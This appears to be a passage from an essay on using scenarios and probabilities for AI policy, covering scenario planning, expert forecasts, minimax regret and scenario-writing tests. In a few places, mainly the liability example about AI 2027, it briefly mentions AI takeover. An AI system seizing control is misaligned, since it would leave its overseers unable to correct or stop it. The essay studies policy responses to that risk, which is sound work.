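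Experts have not settled the original dispute. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, published in 2022, offers a method for calculating likelihoods but acknowledges no consensus on the probability distribution of future emissions.

### Plausible, not probable

Business planners at Oxford don't regard missing probabilities as a gap, because in their method a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", as Ramirez, Lang and colleagues explain in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. They start with the "ghost scenario", the future implicitly assumed in a company's present strategy, and then write other plausible futures that contradict it.

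Unum, an insurer that sells employee benefits in Britain, used this method in 2025. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI causing moderate disruption to jobs. The strategy team wrote three alternative scenarios set in 2040. They differed in whether AI mainly displaced workers or created skilled jobs, and in how much the government intervened. Because Unum insures employees through their employers, it should have some idea of what it would do if there were far fewer employees. Its executives can use the scenarios to check whether they have a response without first agreeing on how likely that outcome is.

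The odds matter again when Unum decides how much to spend. Preparing for mass unemployment might cost £1 million or £100 million, and few boards would spend £100 million on a future they considered a one-in-a-thousand chance. Calling a scenario plausible also implies a rough judgment of its likelihood. *Global-Change Scenarios* argues that even the most extreme scenarios involve such a judgment, because their writers must think them likely enough, given how bad they would be, to be worth considering.

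The Oxford approach works best when the people who use a scenario helped to make it. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes one that spread beyond its intended audience. In 2002 a strategy office in the Pentagon asked the consulting firm Global Business Network to imagine the security effects of abrupt climate change. The consultants wrote a worst case in which ocean currents largely shut down, Europe cools by 6°F by 2020, and shortages of food, water and energy force 400 million people to migrate. They acknowledged that the scenario pushed the limits of what was plausible.

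The Pentagon office knew that it had ordered a speculative scenario. In early 2004, a London newspaper claimed to have obtained the report secretly and used it to attack American climate policy. Other newspapers suggested that the government had suppressed it. The office replied, correctly, that the document was a consultant's speculation and not American policy. The scenario gave no indication of how likely the disaster it described was, and newspaper readers, unlike the office, couldn't ask the consultant.

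### AI scenarios with and without weights

AI researchers are divided in a similar way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible and gives none a probability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of scientists wrote to inform governments, also discusses a range of possible progress to 2030 without assigning probabilities.

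There are good reasons to be cautious about assigning probabilities to AI scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and there is no record of other civilisations developing AGI. In a tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts debate for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but their estimates of AI risk did not converge.

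One analysis found that the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 AI tournament. Another concluded that its AI forecasts were somewhat better than that, though worse than its forecasts on other subjects. Its Brier score on yes-or-no questions about AI was 0.207, modestly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 percent every time.

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes numbers despite such disputes. Its expert panel considers slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that hasn't transformed much. In the rapid one, it is better than any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate one lies between them. In results from November 2025, the average expert expected that in 2030, 28 percent of the panel would pick the slow scenario as the closest match to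 reality and 23 percent would pick the rapid one, leaving about half for the moderate one.

These figures are expected shares of a vote, so they aren't quite probabilities. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario. The wording is still useful because a panel can vote in 2030 even if nobody agrees on a precise test for "transformed".

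The institute has also asked economists and other experts for conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario occurs. For example, it can ask what would happen to employment if AI progress were rapid. Conditional forecasts help locate disagreements. Suppose one person thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while another puts those chances at 60 and 10 percent. Both arrive at a 6 percent chance of catastrophe through rapid progress. Although their totals match, one needs evidence about the speed of AI research and the other needs evidence about safety.

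### The same scenarios with different weights

A reader can combine the two kinds of estimate by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the chance of harm within it and adding the results:

P(harm) = P(harm | slow) × P(slow) + P(harm | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(harm | rapid) × P(rapid)

Here is an invented example for a serious AI disaster before 2035.

| Progress | Chance of the scenario | Chance of disaster within it | Contribution |
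|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Rapid | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.1% |

Suppose a newspaper prints the three scenarios and the chance of disaster within each, but leaves out how likely each scenario is. A reader who weights them equally will put the total risk at 12.3 percent. If the newspaper prints only the slow and rapid scenarios, because they make a better contrast, equal weights give 16 percent. Someone who reads only the rapid scenario may put the risk at 30 percent, and someone who reads only the slow one may put it at 2 percent.

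These readers all accept the same claims about what each future would be like. Their estimates differ by a factor of 15 only because they saw different futures and weighted them differently. This mistake can make people too calm or too afraid, though frightening futures probably attract more readers.

The rapid scenario contributes about two thirds of the total risk despite being the least likely of the three. Whether the slow scenario's probability is 25 or 35 percent therefore matters little, unless the difference changes the rapid scenario's probability. If the rapid scenario's probability fell to 10 percent, with the other two keeping their relative sizes, the total risk would be 6.5 percent. If it rose to 40 percent, the total would be 14.3 percent.

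People who disagree about a scenario's probability may still agree on what to do. Suppose a regulator has decided that a precaution is worth taking if the total risk is above 8 percent. With the same figures for harm, the total risk exceeds that threshold whenever the rapid scenario's probability is above about 16 percent. If one expert puts that probability at 20 percent and another at 40 percent, both estimates justify the precaution.

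The calculation requires the three scenarios to cover every possibility without overlapping. It also takes the chance of disaster within each scenario as given, although for AI that chance may be more disputed than the probabilities of the scenarios.

### Starting with the policy

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) propose a way to work when experts can't fill in such a table. They define deep uncertainty as when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities, or the values for ranking the results. AI meets all three conditions. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's unweighted scenarios, so the essay partly defends his own decision, but it also answers the question of what officials should do without probabilities.

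The usual procedure, which some researchers call "predict-then-act", is to estimate the probabilities and then find the policy with the best expected result. These researchers recommend also working in the opposite direction. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for futures in which it would fail. They ask whether a cheap addition would prevent the failure, and how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before a different policy was better.

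Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), does this with a computer. It generates many futures, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy. Analysts use search methods and statistics to find strategies that perform well across most of these futures, describe where those strategies do badly, and look for ways to protect them.

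Suppose the grid company that wants to close its control room simulates 10,000 futures, and an empty control room works acceptably in 9,100 of them. The other 900 mostly combine frequent heatwaves with a successful cyberattack. Either problem alone is manageable, so a team studying them one at a time would have missed the combination. The company then reruns the simulations with six former operators who are paid to train every spring and stay on call, and failures drop to 200. It still doesn't know how likely a cyberattack is in a hot summer, but it knows that this is the question to study and that the operators would prevent most of the failures.

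A company following predict-then-act could run the same 10,000 simulations and report the average cost, but that average would be meaningful only if the simulated futures appeared in proportion to their real chances. For the same reason, success in 9,100 simulations does not imply a 91 percent probability of success.

Convergence Analysis gives an AI example with far fewer futures. Anthropic has considered three possibilities, in which making advanced AI safe is easy, difficult or nearly impossible. It plans to develop safer training methods and better ways to measure how safe a system is. If safety is easy, the measurements would show that the systems are safe. If it is nearly impossible, the measurements could help persuade people of the danger. This is an argument for a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many scenarios even if it is best in none. A full comparison would test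 rival policies, including not training the most advanced systems at all, against the same three futures.

Planners also have to test uncertainties in combination, because judging each one separately can hide how they interact. In another example from Convergence Analysis, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy safety problems to hard ones. But if the problems are easy, she might want AGI sooner to get its benefits earlier.

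### Choosing the smallest regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between policies without any probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy in that future:

regret = best payoff in that future − this policy's payoff

The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government is considering light rules for AI companies (X), licences and regular inspections (Y), or strict limits on new systems (Z). The payoffs below are invented, and regrets are in brackets.

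| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret | Largest regret without the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: light rules | 10 (0) | 6 (2) | 0 (9) | 9 | 9 |
| Y: inspections | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | 4 (5) | 5 | 5 |
| Z: strict limits | 2 (8) | 4 (4) | 9 (0) | 8 | 4 |

If the table includes all three futures, the government should choose inspections, because their largest regret is no more than 5. If its advisers leave out the plateau, strict limits become the better choice, with a largest regret of 4. The choice changes because strict limits do worst in the plateau, where AI stops improving and they hold back a technology that wasn't very dangerous.

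Someone who took all her futures from *AI 2027* would be in this position, because neither of its endings includes a plateau. A government could just as easily make the opposite mistake by considering only the plateau and steady progress. It would find that X and Y both have a largest regret of 2, and it might choose light rules because they are cheaper to administer.

Adding a future can also change the answer, even if that future has only a one-in-a-billion chance. If X and Y score 0 and Z scores 10 in a fourth future, the largest regrets become 10 for X, 10 for Y and 8 for Z, so the rule recommends strict limits. People using minimax regret therefore still have to judge likelihood when they decide which futures belong in the table.

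This weakness is serious for AI. If a government gives extinction a payoff of minus a million, the policy that best prevents extinction will win whenever the table includes an extinction scenario. People who disagree about how likely extinction is will then argue about whether to include the scenario, which is harder to resolve because the only answers are yes and no.

Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. In the original table, strict limits have a higher expected value than inspections only if rapid progress is more than 44 percent likely. That threshold applies if the only alternative is steady progress, and it rises to about 55 percent if the only alternative is a plateau. Light rules beat inspections only if a plateau is more than 50 percent likely. Anyone who puts rapid progress below 44 percent and a plateau below 50 percent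 should therefore prefer inspections, whether they think the chance of rapid progress is 5 percent or 40 percent.

People can use a threshold like this without agreeing on the probability. Lempert and colleagues distinguish between a probability meant to describe the world and one that summarises which beliefs would favour which policy. They warn that decision-makers tend to mistake the second kind for the first. For example, a minister told that strict limits are the better policy if the probability is above 44 percent might later remember 44 percent as an expert's estimate of the probability.

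They also accept that their approach involves judgment. Analysts choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to compare, and a critic should always ask what they have left out. Predict-then-act may be better when scientists understand a problem well, or when no policy can protect against several dangers at once. Some people think no policy can do this for AI, because the measures that would prevent a takeover would also eliminate most of AI's benefits. In their view, AI may have no policy equivalent to the inspections in the table.

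The grid company can also simulate its own network, but nobody has a trustworthy model of how a superintelligent system would behave. Convergence Analysis describes a study that combined 14 features of the AI future into about 15 million scenarios. A computer can list them all in seconds, but it can't calculate what a treaty would achieve in each one.

### Testing a plan by writing it out

Analysts can spot some flawed policies without comparing them across many futures. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes the simpler test of trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each person or government in the story is acting in its own interests. If she can't write such a story, the policy probably has a problem.

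For example, many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. The AI Futures Project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks "Then what?" Suppose America gets there a year early and China starts an emergency programme to catch up. America could sabotage the Chinese programme, offer China a licence, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth. Anyone writing a scenario has to choose what America does next, which people can avoid when they only talk about winning.

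Writing a scenario can also expose a bad analogy. Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers, and someone who writes a scenario in which they respond to AGI the same way has to say which jobs the workers retrain for and why AGI couldn't do those jobs too. The writer might suggest work that customers want a human to do, but then has to consider whether there would be enough of it.

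While writing the story, the team found a problem in its own plan. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, but inspectors would need technology for checking compliance that didn't exist yet. The team added a crash programme for this technology earlier in the story and changed its policy priorities as a result.

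Its example about liability is less convincing. The team imagines that Congress has made AI companies pay for any harm they cause, and asks how this would help in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or risk losing its lead. It would help very little, because no court can collect damages after a takeover. But the team concedes that supporters of liability may be worried about something else, such as criminals misusing AI, and that a law can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. Supporters of a modest policy could write a story in which it matters, then ask how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to write it.

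The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. A scenario doesn't show which details are essential or which ones the writer is confident about, so critics may spend their time on trivia. Writing that something happens "with 38% probability" would be awkward in the middle of a story. Officials with ten minutes to spare would rather read a list. Someone who has written a detailed plan may also feel surer of it while still being confused about the parts they skipped.

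The team thinks the biggest risk may be relying too heavily on one scenario. Even its best guess about the future could be unlikely, and the simulation heuristic can make a future seem more probable to the person who has described it. The team therefore wants policies that would work in many plausible worlds. It regards a convincing story as a minimum requirement, like a blueprint that a construction company must supply but that doesn't guarantee it the contract.

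The comparison to a blueprint makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. An engineer can check a blueprint against well-tested facts about steel and concrete, but there are no such facts about how Chinese leaders would respond to a treaty. A writer who likes a policy can always make the other characters reasonable, and Scott Alexander acknowledged that *AI 2040* does so with the American government. One commenter on the team's proposal also doubted that leaders follow their countries' interests closely enough for the test to work, and thought that a single personal insult could change American AI policy.

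If a policy's opponents wrote the next chapter of a scenario, the author would have less control over it. The team's tabletop exercises have a similar effect because none of the players has to cooperate with the plan. If a determined opponent playing Congress eliminates the inspectors' budget, the planners learn of a weakness that no probability estimate would have shown them.

### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

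In an experiment with management students making a strategic decision, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and made the students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. This is encouraging, though the students didn't face the long-term consequences of their decisions.

Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts judging long-term transport investments. Using several scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. They rated an investment more highly after considering a scenario in which it was useful, and less highly after one in which it wasn't. They also came to prefer investments that left more room to change course.

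Advocates of scenarios hope to see this preference for flexibility, and it makes sense when the future is uncertain. The other result is a reason for caution, because if experts change their opinion of a project according to the scenario they see, whoever selects the scenarios has considerable power over the decision. A government's advisers would probably be more enthusiastic about strict limits if it showed them only scenarios of rapid AI progress than if it showed them only plateaus.

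Neither study shows whether the decisions turned out well, which is hard to measure when the results take decades to appear. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) credit scenario planning with more flexible strategies, better conversations and less overconfidence, though some of the research they describe is less favorable. They specialize in the method and were introducing a journal issue on its value to managers.

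One study examined climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about their methods or assumptions, and only some showed that the exercise had changed an investment or how they managed risk. The researchers concluded that many companies treated the exercise as a formality. The companies' assumptions also varied so much that investors couldn't compare them, and a company could pick whichever scenarios made it look safe. A law that required AI companies to publish scenarios could easily lead to reports with the same problems, unless it also specified some of the scenarios and required each company to say what it would do differently in each one.

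Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which has long run American human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team wrote three scenarios that accounted for growing commercial and foreign competition. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role.

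Over the following years, the centre nevertheless formed partnerships with industry and adopted much of what the rejected scenarios had recommended. The study, co-written by someone who had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, credits the scenarios with starting this change. That may be right, but commercial spaceflight was also developing, and in 2020 a private company carried NASA astronauts into orbit. The centre might have changed by then without the scenarios.
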